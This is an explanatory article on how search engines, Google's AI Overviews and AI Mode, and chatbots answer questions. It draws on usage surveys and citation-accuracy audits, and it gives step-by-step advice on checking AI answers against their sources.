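# Finding, checking and trusting information online in the age of generative AI

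## How a search engine, an AI summary and a chatbot answer a question

People used to look things up online by typing a few words into a search engine and choosing from a list of links. Many now read an answer written by a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model often bases its answer on web pages that a search engine fetched moments earlier. Readers mostly see these answers in AI summaries and chatbots. An AI summary appears on a search results page; Google's version, the AI Overview, usually sits above the ordinary links. A chatbot is a conversational product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, that may or may not search the web before it replies.

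The answer to "How often do adults need a tetanus booster?" depends on where the person lives and why they ask, so advice written for one country can mislead readers in another. The long-standing advice in the United States is a booster every ten years, or sooner after a dirty wound. In the United Kingdom, adults who had all five routine doses do not normally need further boosters, though some travellers and some injured people do.

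### A ranked list of links

In its guide for website owners, Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving results. There is no central register of web pages, so Google runs programs called crawlers, which find new pages mainly by following links from known pages. A crawler downloads the pages it finds, unless the site's owner has blocked it or the page requires a login. Indexing software then analyses the text, titles and images, groups near-identical pages, picks one page to represent each group, and records details such as that page's language and the country it serves. Some pages drop out at every stage, and Google does not guarantee that any page will be included. Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of pages.

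When someone types the tetanus question, Google's software searches this stored index and ranks the matching pages. The ranking depends on hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, so a reader in Leeds will probably see a British health page near the top. Google doesn't accept payment for a higher place in the ranking; it sells advertisements separately.

By this point Google has chosen which pages to show and in what order. The reader still has to pick a link, notice which country the page is for and how old it is, and work out whether a health service or a vaccine seller wrote it. If two pages disagree, the reader has to find out why.

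Most people judged search results quickly, clicking one of the top few and looking for a name they knew. Professional fact-checkers had a better habit of leaving a source to see what others said about it, which the Stanford researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew called lateral reading. A lateral reader who finds tetanus advice from an unfamiliar "immunisation institute" searches for the institute's name before considering its arguments. Wineburg and McGrew also watched historians and students, who tended to stay on the page, where an official-looking logo or web address could fool them.

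The older way of searching had problems too. A high place in the list looked like an endorsement, but poor pages could rise to the top on obscure subjects, where little good material exists. Google calls these gaps "data voids" in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). It also acknowledges that ordinary results lean one way when most of the web does, and that they vary with the wording of a question. For example, "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" can bring back different material. Google also showed single answers at the top of the page before it used language models to write them. From the mid-2010s, it displayed a passage from one website in a box above the links, and some of those passages were wrong.

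### A summary above the links

When someone enters a query in the same search box, Google's software first decides whether to produce an AI summary. Google aims to show these summaries, called AI Overviews, when they add something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in their quality. It tries to avoid showing them for highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may withhold them for breaking news. Google tells website owners that, as a result, they "often don't trigger".

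Google does not publish the thresholds it uses to decide when to show an AI Overview, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They ran tens of thousands of trending American searches and found that those phrased as questions produced an AI Overview almost seven times as often as other searches. So "how often do adults need a tetanus booster" is more likely to produce one than "tetanus booster adults". The reader has not asked for a machine-written answer in either case, and Xu and colleagues suspect that many people do not realise they are reading one.

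To write the summary, Google uses retrieval-augmented generation, which it also calls grounding. It first fetches web pages, and the model then writes its answer from them. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, from November 2026, describes the procedure. The account that follows comes from *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026), in which the search journalist Barry Schwartz quotes the document's main steps.

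The software starts with the ranked search results for the reader's own words, checks that they are relevant, and passes snippets from them to the model. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's examples for a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds are "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For the tetanus question, the extra searches might be about boosters after an injury or during pregnancy. The model then writes a response from what it has found and cites pages that support it. Google's software chooses which of those links to display, balancing relevance and quality with a clear layout and a variety of sources. The summary goes through further checks before it appears.

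The model receives snippets, so a qualifying sentence further down a page may never reach it. Google's guide for website owners describes this step more loosely, as reviewing "specific information" from the pages, so it is unclear how much of each page the model uses. Links are added after the text is written. Each link records a match between a statement and a page, and that match can be wrong even when the statement is right.

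AI Overviews can cite pages that don't rank at the top of the ordinary results. A page can qualify if it is in Google's index, is eligible to appear with a snippet, and belongs to a site included in the AI features. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. They infer that Google uses a separate mechanism to select sources for its summaries. Query fan-out could explain part of the gap, since each extra search returns its own results.

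When Google shows an AI summary, its system has already chosen the pages, reconciled their information and determined, rightly or wrongly, whose advice applies. The reader still decides whether to believe the summary and whether to open a link.

Google's AI Mode goes further and replaces the page of links with a chat. It has its own tab and accepts follow-up questions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*), and it splits a request into many searches before writing a single response. When Google launched AI Mode, it warned that AI Mode and AI Overviews would probably give different responses and links for the same query because they used different models and techniques. When confidence in an answer is low, AI Mode can show a list of links instead.

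The chat format can also cause confusion that a fresh search does not. AI Mode carries context from one question to the next, so a user who has compared cats and dogs can ask "Which one lives longer?" without naming them again. Google acknowledges that AI Mode sometimes loses this context and sometimes carries it over when the user doesn't want it to. Someone who asks about a toddler's vaccinations and then about their own tetanus booster could get the toddler's schedule.

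### A chatbot's reply

A chatbot can answer the tetanus question without looking at any web pages. Training a model on an enormous amount of text adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights come to reflect facts that appear often in the text, but the model does not keep copies of the original pages to consult. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes knowledge in this form as static, undated and impossible to audit. A chatbot may reply "every ten years" because many pages in its training data contained that advice, but neither the company nor the reader can identify the page responsible, and the reply will not reflect any change to the advice made after the training data ended.

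Alternatively, the chatbot searches first and then uses retrieval-augmented generation, much as an AI summary does. The user can often ask for a search; otherwise the product decides whether to run one, and companies rarely explain how. Google showed one method to developers who built on its earlier Gemini models. Software scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for how much it would benefit from fresh search results, and by default the model searched only if the score was at least 0.3. A question about last night's football would score high. The tetanus question might well score below 0.3, because vaccine advice changes slowly. The chatbot would then answer from its training, and if the advice had changed since, which is rare, the answer would miss the change.

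Links give a reader some idea of where a reply came from. A reply without links probably came from the model's training, but one with links may also draw on training, because the model can use what it learned there to fill gaps in the pages it receives.

After a search, the reader can open the pages and check which country the advice is for. Without a search, the reader has to start looking elsewhere. Asking the chatbot to name its source does not solve this unless it then runs a search, because a model can produce a plausible reference to a page that does not exist.

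### Where errors enter

Some errors are in the source pages before the model writes anything. Soon after AI Overviews launched in 2024, they advised people to eat rocks and to glue cheese onto pizza (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026, *The Rise of AI Search*). The first suggestion came from a satirical article and the second from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. In a list of links, the site's name and the jokes around it would have warned most readers, but the summary left those clues out. Google later limited AI Overviews on searches with few good sources and tried to keep satire out. Other bad pages are created deliberately. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* covers attempts to steer Google's AI answers and the company's response.

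An AI answer can also misstate a reliable page. Aral and colleagues describe a Google answer stating that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study behind it had found the higher risk among women who had decided against an abortion. A reader could discover the reversal only by opening the study. On tetanus, a similar error would turn "every ten years, or after five if the wound is dirty" into "every five years". People misread pages too, but a person who clicks through has the original in front of them.

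Outdated pages can mislead people whether they use a search engine, an AI summary or a chatbot. A search engine can rank an old leaflet highly, an AI summary can reproduce its contents accurately, and a chatbot may have been trained on it. Someone who opens a search result may see a date at the top of the page. A summary that merges four pages into one sentence doesn't date that sentence, and a chatbot's answer from training has no page date attached.

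AI answers can also contain details that come from no page, which people in the field call hallucinations. Aral and colleagues cite a test that used a made-up idea, "Jevin's theory of social echoes". The AI search engine Perplexity and the Arc browser's search tool both described the theory confidently and gave false references. A ranked search cannot fail in this way because it only lists existing pages, though these may be irrelevant or contain somebody else's invention. Google argues that grounding makes such inventions less likely, but acknowledges that AI Mode may still, in rare cases, "confidently present information that is inaccurate".

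The last kind of error is a mismatch between a statement and its source. A claim is supported if the page cited for it backs it up. Xu and colleagues judged about one claim in nine in AI Overviews to be unsupported, and they separate pages that contradict the claim from pages that do not address it. An unsupported claim can still be true. "Every ten years" may be the right advice for an American reader even if the linked page covers only the symptoms of tetanus. The same advice may be wrong for a British reader even if the linked page, written for Americans, fully supports it. A reader who finds the sentence on the linked page has checked the citation, but still has to ask whether the page is right, current and meant for them.

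### From ChatGPT to late 2026

These products arrived within four years:

- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, which at first answered only from training.
- **May 2023:** Google began a public trial of AI summaries under the name Search Generative Experience. By October the company was adding links that supported its descriptions of websites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative Experience Gains "Supportive" Links In About This Result* (2023).
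- **May 2024:** Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. Aral and colleagues found them in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 in 2025.
- **October 2024:** OpenAI introduced ChatGPT search, which gave the chatbot current web pages and links.
- **March 2025:** Google opened AI Mode as an opt-in trial. The title of its May edition, Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), no longer contained the word "experiment".
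- **October 2025:** OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser built around ChatGPT. It lasted about ten months, as Hale (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, reported.
- **October 2026:** OpenAI announced GPT-6 for all users on October 7 and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, both listed in OpenAI's *Recent news*.
- **November 2026:** Google extended a Gemini 4 model, Carbon, to more paying users of AI Mode. It also stopped naming the model at the top of the AI Mode screen, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*.

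Google also made links more prominent during 2026. In the spring, it announced more links beside the text they support, as Search Engine Journal reported in *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. In October, Budaraju's *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (2026) promised clearer links and more context about sources. In November, Google began showing a "Dive Deeper" section of related articles below AI Mode answers, according to Keverenge's *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode* (2026).

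The three routes are converging. Haynes (2026) argues in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that ordinary search, AI Overviews and AI Mode are becoming one product. In late November, a button on Google's home page began to switch the search box between ordinary search and AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*). OpenAI has been making ChatGPT more like a search engine by testing lists of web results without an AI answer (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats*).

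## Choosing where to ask: who now uses AI to look things up

Someone with a question can take it to a search engine, a chatbot or, increasingly, a product that combines the two. In early November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, said ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). In late February it had 900 million weekly users, CTV News reported. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). A monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month, and some people use both products, so the totals can't be added together.

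### What people ask ChatGPT for

These totals include people who use AI to draft emails, write code or make pictures. Researchers at OpenAI and Harvard analysed about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, without anyone reading the messages. They classed 24% of use as seeking information, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, so that share would be roughly 600 million a day.

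United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the same study classed 49% of messages as "asking", 40% as "doing" and 11% as "expressing". The 49% is about twice the earlier 24% because it comes from sorting messages by what the user wants back rather than by topic. A pupil who wants photosynthesis explained, for example, is asking, but the topic is tutoring, which accounts for about one message in ten. The 24% is closer to the share of messages that look up a fact, since the 49% also includes requests for advice and explanation.

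OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) uses more recent logs and finds that practical guidance, writing and information seeking were still the leading uses of ChatGPT. Asking was still the largest category outside work. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as elsewhere. OpenAI's figures cover only personal accounts, so they leave out most use through employers and universities.

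About 80% of the early users had typically masculine names, but that gap has since closed. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) found that richer and younger American households took up ChatGPT faster, and that the gap was still widening at the end of 2024. The age gap may have started to narrow since then. OpenAI reports that people over 35 send a larger share of messages in almost every country than a year ago, although it knows only the ages that users choose to give.

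### One-fifth of Google's searches

In the same November interview, Fry said that ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached about one-fifth of Google's volume. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) explains that OpenAI counts only questions that send ChatGPT to the web, and adds that traffic data give a different picture. OpenAI did not give a source for its Google figure, as *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) also points out.

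This way of counting misses some of the change. If ChatGPT answers the tetanus question from its training, the question is left out, even if the person would once have typed it into Google. The count can also change when people's habits don't, because the software often determines whether a search happens. A new model that searches more readily would immediately raise ChatGPT's total. MediaPost reported that Semrush, which sells search-marketing tools, found that the share of ChatGPT sessions with web search varied between 15% and 66% from October 2024 to February 2026, falling in every month from November 2025 onward.

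Still, Shi and colleagues note that the European Commission has classed ChatGPT as a "very large" search engine since August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

### Who gets news from a chatbot

For news, the broadest evidence is the annual Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The 2026 edition draws on a survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets, mostly countries. The share who had used a chatbot for news in the past week rose from 7% to 10% (Reuters Institute, *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report*, 2026).

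Weekly use of chatbots for news doubled in South Korea, to 14%, and in Greece, to 12%, but did not rise in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany. The British figure, 4%, was the lowest of any country. In general, use has grown fastest where people already got their news from social media and search, and slowest where they go directly to news sites.

Younger people are also more likely to use chatbots for news. In the youngest group 17% do so each week, compared with 5% in the oldest, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Interest in news matters about as much as age. Among the keenest followers of news 18% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of people who check the news once a day. Asking a chatbot about the news takes some effort, whereas people often come across news on social media while doing something else.

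Headlines about "people using AI" can refer to any of these:

- **Having used a chatbot at all.** By February 2024, 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Blank and colleagues cite. That figure is now old, and it includes people who tried it once.
- **Using one every week.** In six countries, weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Weekly use for news is much lower, at 10% across the 48 markets.
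- **Relying on one as the main source of news.** Only 1% of people do.

Combined categories can also mislead readers. The Reuters Institute found that 52% of 18- to 24-year-olds mainly get their news from "social media, video networks, and AI chatbots". Chatbots contribute little to that total. Across all ages, 54% of people get news from social media or video networks, and including chatbots raises the figure to 56%. So only about 2% of people get news from chatbots but not from social media or video networks.

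Among people who ask chatbots about news, the most common use is asking follow-up questions, at 42%. About a third each ask for the latest news, for summaries, and for a judgement on whether a source is reliable. Summaries are the most common use in Canada and the United Kingdom, while getting the latest news is the most common in Taiwan and South Korea.

All these figures cover only standalone chatbots. Reading an AI Overview about an election does not count as using a chatbot, so the survey understates how many people read AI answers about the news.

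### Do 4% or 42% click through?

Reports on this survey differ by a factor of ten on how often people click through from a chatbot to the original news source. PPC Land describes it as a survey of chatbot users, only 4% of whom "always" or "often" click through. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% beside a figure for active users, which could lead readers to think it is also a share of chatbot users. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, puts the share of chatbot users who click through that often at 42%.

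Both numbers in the Digital News Report are correct shares of different groups. The 4% is a share of all respondents in the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about clicking, including those who never use a chatbot for news. The 42% is a share of the 9% who do use one, and 42% of 9% is 3.8%, which rounds to 4%.

As a second check, 14% of people in South Korea use chatbots for news, and 56% of those users say they click through. Multiplying the two gives 7.8%, close to the survey's figure of 8% for all South Koreans.

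The same arithmetic works for search engines and social media. Dividing the share of everyone by the share of users gives a rough estimate of how many people use each one for news:

| Source of news | Everyone who always or often clicks through | Its news users who do | Implied share using it for news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 4% | 42% | about 10% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% | about 43% |
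| Social media | 17% | 36% | about 47% |

Chatbot users report clicking through to sources about as often as search users do. The 4% is low mainly because few people use chatbots for news, as Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the Digital News Report, explains in an episode of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). Someone who mistakes the 4% for a share of chatbot users would wrongly conclude that almost nobody who asks a chatbot about the news opens a source.

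People don't always report their own behavior accurately, though. They may forget, or want to seem careful, and browsing records show far fewer visits to other sites from ChatGPT than from Google. Before comparing such percentages, it helps to check which group of people each one covers.

### Whether chatbots replace search

Browsing records are a better test of whether people who start using chatbots stop using search engines. Shi and colleagues followed American households' desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025, counting searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo.

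The study first compared 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly with households that would start later. Before starting, the new users made about 35 searches a week. In the first four weeks, they made about nine more than the comparison suggested they would have otherwise. Their searches then declined, and after about five months were down by 14 a week, or 39%.

ChatGPT may not have caused that decline. A family might start using it during a job hunt, for example, which would itself bring a burst of searches that later fades. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account, which allowed a fairer test because households could not choose the date. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT.

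ChatGPT use rose after the change, but overall, ordinary searching did not detectably change. The estimate is imprecise, and a rise or fall of three or four searches a week would fit the data. Households that had searched fewer than about 18 times a week cut their searches by 3.7 a week, or 36%, while heavier searchers showed no detectable fall.

Extra ChatGPT sessions alone can't easily explain the 36% fall, since the lighter searchers added only about one session every nine weeks. If the whole fall is real, most of it probably came from ChatGPT conversations they were already having, which could now include current information from the web.

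Whether people use a chatbot instead of a search engine also seems to depend on what they are looking for. Blank and colleagues cite earlier research by Padilla and colleagues, who found that searches for information declined after people took up language models, while searches to reach a particular website did not. A chatbot can explain a mortgage, but someone who types their bank's name into Google usually wants to log in. Blank and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data from more than 200,000 households between 2021 and 2024. To separate ChatGPT's effect from existing differences between households that did and didn't adopt it, they used each household's browsing in 2021 to predict adoption. Adoption reduced browsing time most on the kinds of site that a chatbot can stand in for, such as search and news.

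Yet Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the number of Google queries was rising at its fastest yearly rate in five years, and credited the company's AI investments, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Some of that growth could come from the follow-up questions that AI Mode encourages. The Digital News Report found that the share of people under 35 who use search as their main gateway to news fell by only three percentage points, and the share among older people did not change.

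Chatbots are probably replacing some searches in some households while the total number of questions people ask online grows. But neither set of browsing records covers phones, and both end before ChatGPT's growth in 2026. The pattern could be quite different in a household that now asks most of its questions on a phone.

### Feeds, digests and shopping advice

People also find things online without asking. Google Discover, a feed for phones, suggests news, videos and older articles based on a person's interests and past searches. The Reuters Institute found that its use was growing overall, but publishers cannot rely on appearing in it. The British newspaper group Reach told investors that visits from Discover had fallen by 46% in half a year, as Google favoured videos and posts by ordinary users. Readers who suspect that search results are one-sided can reword the question, but to find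 what a feed left out they have to search separately.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 35% say they do so to bring together stories from different outlets, and 36% to summarise complicated ones. These readers let the chatbot select stories as well as summarise them. A third of chatbot news users also ask whether a source is reliable, and the answer can determine whether they open it.

People also ask AI what to buy. OpenAI says users increasingly come to ChatGPT for fresh information about people, products and finance, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Browsing data studied by Shi and colleagues may reflect this. Visits from ordinary search engines to brands' own websites fell by about 27% after ChatGPT's web search opened to everyone, perhaps because ChatGPT was answering questions about the brands' products. The result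 is weak, and it shrank when the researchers used a different statistical method.

Shopping questions also attract advertisers. OpenAI said its trial of advertising in ChatGPT reached more than $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. It now plans to show pictures of sponsored products as well as company names and links, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI заявила про стрімке зростання пошуку через ChatGPT* (2026). Someone who asks ChatGPT which kettle to buy should therefore check which products in the reply are advertisements, as they would on a page of Google results.

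## Tracing an AI answer to its sources

The links in an AI answer let a reader compare what the model wrote with the pages it drew on. Few people have time to check a whole answer this way, but checking the one or two claims that matter is often enough.

### Checking an answer by hand

1. Split the answer into single claims. "Adults need a tetanus booster every ten years, or after five if a wound is dirty" contains two, and a page can support the first without mentioning the second.
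2. Open the page linked to each claim. An AI Overview shows three of its sources at once and keeps the rest behind a "Show all" button or small link icons.
3. Find the passage. It helps to search the page for a name or figure from the claim, since the model will probably have reworded the sentence. Check that each figure belongs to the same thing on the page as in the answer, because a model can copy two correct numbers and swap them.
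4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.

Xu and colleagues used a slightly finer set of marks when they checked 98,020 claims from AI Overviews in spring 2026. These are some of their examples, with the share of all claims that received each mark:

| Claim in the AI Overview | On the cited pages | Mark | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same fact in nearly the same words | Supported | 84.6% |
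| The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | The previous year's finishing time and the show's usual length | Loosely supported | 4.4% |
| Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another | Sources conflict | 1.4% |
| The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | A flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit | Contradicted | 2.7% |
| Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | Not addressed | 7.0% |

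If a page contradicts a claim, the reader has good reason to reject the claim, or at least to look further, but if the page doesn't address it, the reader needs another source.

An AI answer may cite several pages for a statement that only one of them supports. In December 2025, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026) searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua that was due to take place later that night. The AI Overview listed Paul as the winner and cited several pages. The claim that he had won appeared in only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

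Some AI answers have no links to follow. Aral and colleagues found references in only 50% of Google's AI answers about Covid, compared with 92% of those on other subjects. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs in a study of Swiss queries by Schulte and colleagues.

Anyone who might want to check an AI answer later should save it with its links, because the same search may not bring it back. When Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for the same search on two different days, the two overviews cited exactly the same pages only 0.24% of the time. Aral and colleagues suggest opening at least two primary sources behind the answer when a decision involves health, money, law or civic matters.

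### One claim in nine, more than half of summaries

To check claims in bulk, Xu and colleagues ran the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States each day from March 13 to April 21, 2026. They used a fresh browser for each search so that earlier browsing could not affect the results. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split the summaries into claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages. It found 11.0% of claims unsupported, including those on which the sources conflicted. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.

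The true rate could be lower. The researchers did not read social media posts or watch videos, and about 60% of the contradicted and unaddressed claims came from summaries that cited at least one post or video. If those posts and videos supported every such claim, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the rate, because Google's forecasts often came from a live feed and the cited page had changed by the time the researchers copied it.

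In other respects the test was lenient. It counted loosely supported claims as supported, and it accepted a claim if any page cited in the summary backed it up, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. A reader who opens only the nearest link will probably find more claims that the linked page doesn't support.

Sources supported claims about health most often (94.8%), followed by claims about politics (93.7%). But Xu and colleagues found little connection between the quality of the sources and whether they supported the claims, so a link to a respected site doesn't guarantee that the claim appears there.

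When 11% of claims are unsupported, the share of summaries containing at least one such claim is much higher. If a summary contains 13 claims and each has an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all 13 are supported is 0.89¹³, or about 22%. About 78% of such summaries would therefore contain at least one unsupported claim.

The measured figure was lower, at 58.1%. Unsupported claims tend to occur together. Xu and colleagues found 10,816 of them in 4,350 summaries, an average of about 2.5 each, and 64 summaries had no supported claims. If the model misreads a page, every claim it takes from that page may be wrong, and a weather summary can consist almost entirely of figures that no longer match the page. Summaries also range from no claims to 64, and very short ones have fewer chances to go wrong, which would bring the figure below 78% even if errors were independent.

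The software extracted a mean of 12.9 claims per summary across all the summaries and 13.1 across the 7,491 that the researchers could check, with a median of 12. But it missed some claims. In 100 summaries it listed 1,379, and human readers found another 273. In one of the study's examples, a summary about the 2026 NFL Draft names ESPN among the broadcasters, but the list of extracted claims omits ESPN's broadcast. The real average is probably about 15 claims per summary. The share of summaries with an unsupported claim could therefore be above 58%, unless the unread social media pages support enough of the claims that seemed unsupported.

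Earlier audits found more problems, though they covered other products and often counted differently:

- In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, Martinez reports.
- In 2024, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well ChatGPT search identified the sources of quotations. It was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts.
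- In 2025, a follow-up study found that AI search engines cited incorrect news sources 60% of the time. Grok's error rate was 94%.
- Also in 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues checked medical answers. Even for one of the best systems, about 30% of claims were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses lacked complete support.

The last three results appear in the review by Aral and colleagues. The difference between the 51.5% from 2023 and the 89% of claims supported in 2026 should not be treated as progress, because the 2023 figure counts whole sentences, and a sentence fails if any of its claims is unsupported.

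### Why estimates of AI Overviews run from 13.7% to 67%

Published figures for how often a Google search produces an AI Overview differ by a factor of almost five, mostly because researchers chose different searches.

Aral and colleagues took 11,372 English-language searches from public collections and ran them in both 2024 and 2025, so any change came from Google rather than from users' habits. The 2025 data covered 243 countries, but the comparison over time covers only the seven that already had AI Overviews in 2024. In the United States, the share of searches with an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%.

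The 13.7% from Xu and colleagues is more recent, but it doesn't show that AI Overviews became rarer. About half of their trending searches were about sports, and only 4,198 of the 55,393, or 8%, were questions. In the collection used by Aral and colleagues, 66% were questions. Xu and colleagues saw an AI Overview for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. With the mix of searches that Aral and colleagues used, those rates would give:

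0.665 × 64.7% + 0.335 × 9.5% ≈ 46%

The number of questions alone accounts for about three-fifths of the gap between 13.7% and 67%. Some of the rest probably comes from Google's caution about breaking news, which many trending searches are about.

Grossman and colleagues got a similar range within a single study, using the same method throughout December 2025. AI Overviews appeared for:

- 94.6% of requests for explanations, taken from a Reddit forum
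- 93.8% of questions about what a particular American politician is known for
- 51.5% of a general sample of real searches
- 17.4% of shopping searches typed as keywords, such as "star lamp projector galaxy", but 92% when the researchers turned them into questions
- 8.1% of trending searches.

Of these figures, 51.5% is the best guide to ordinary searching, although the sample comes from a collection published in 2020. Agarwal and Sen found a share of about 42% in their field experiment, which matches Aral and colleagues' American figure for 2024 only by coincidence.

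Google can also change the figure by changing its policy on a subject. Aral and colleagues found AI answers for 1% of Covid searches in 2024 and 66% in 2025, though they classed only 74 of their searches as about Covid. They link the rise to President Trump's January 2025 order ending federal efforts against online misinformation, and say it happened "almost overnight". But they have data only from late 2024 and from August 2025 onward, so they can't tell when the change happened or what caused it.

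### Whether the cited sites are more credible than ordinary results

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search results did. Xu and colleagues found the opposite. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites, the sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732 and those on the first page of results 0.611. For comparison, Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

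Xu and colleagues suggest that the rating scales could explain the disagreement. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts sites into broad categories, and merged the "medium" and "low" credibility groups. They also had ratings for only about a fifth of the sites. But when Xu and colleagues repeated their own analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, AI Overviews still scored higher, so the scale can't be the whole explanation.

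A more likely reason is the choice of searches and of links to compare. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, about 32 per search, and half of them led to social media and similar platforms, which score poorly. Only 14% of links in AI Overviews did. The result changes when the comparison is limited to the links nearest the top:

| Ordinary links counted | Their average score | AI Overview average for the same searches |
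|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

Most people click near the top, where the ordinary results are slightly more credible. AI Overviews' lead also shrank to less than 0.01 when Xu and colleagues kept only sites covered by either of two other rating lists. This fits the idea that AI Overviews do better mainly by leaving out social media. The searches also differ. Trending topics lead to news sites more often than the general-knowledge questions that Aral and colleagues used.

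For questions about politicians, Grossman and colleagues found only a small difference in source credibility between AI Overviews and ordinary search results. Of the sources with a rating, 11.4% in AI Overviews had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results. The share was 15.0% for Gemini, Google's chatbot. Government and educational sites also appeared less often in AI Overviews and Gemini than in ordinary results.

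Overall, the evidence doesn't show that AI Overviews draw on clearly better or worse sites than a careful reader would find near the top of the search results.

### Which sites AI answers rely on

AI Overviews link to a fairly wide range of sites. In the data from Xu and colleagues, the five most-cited sites (YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and *USA Today*) received 20% of the citations, while the top five sites in ordinary search results received 47% of the links. More than half of the sites cited in AI Overviews appeared only once in 40 days.

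Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews benefit smaller sites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 busiest sites more often than ordinary results did. Grossman and colleagues found the reverse, though the difference across all sources was only 1.3 percentage points. The difference was larger among first-listed sources, where the top 1,000 sites made up 40.0% in AI Overviews and 52.7% in ordinary results. The two teams used different searches and popularity rankings.

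Citations can be much more concentrated in other products. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions in Chinese and English to ten AI search products. DeepSeek's 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of its citations, while those of Baidu's Wenxin received 70.8%. The top 20 also differed between products. For an average pair, only about a fifth of the sites on either list were on both.

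The sites cited again depend on the questions asked. Reddit was the most-cited site in Google's AI answers in this study, which included many requests for product advice and opinions, but it received less than 1% of citations in the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran.

Some AI products also favour sites owned by the company that makes them. Almost a quarter of the citations in Baidu's Wenxin went to Baidu-owned sites, nearly 14 times those sites' share on other products. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited YouTube and Google's own pages more often than ordinary Google results did.

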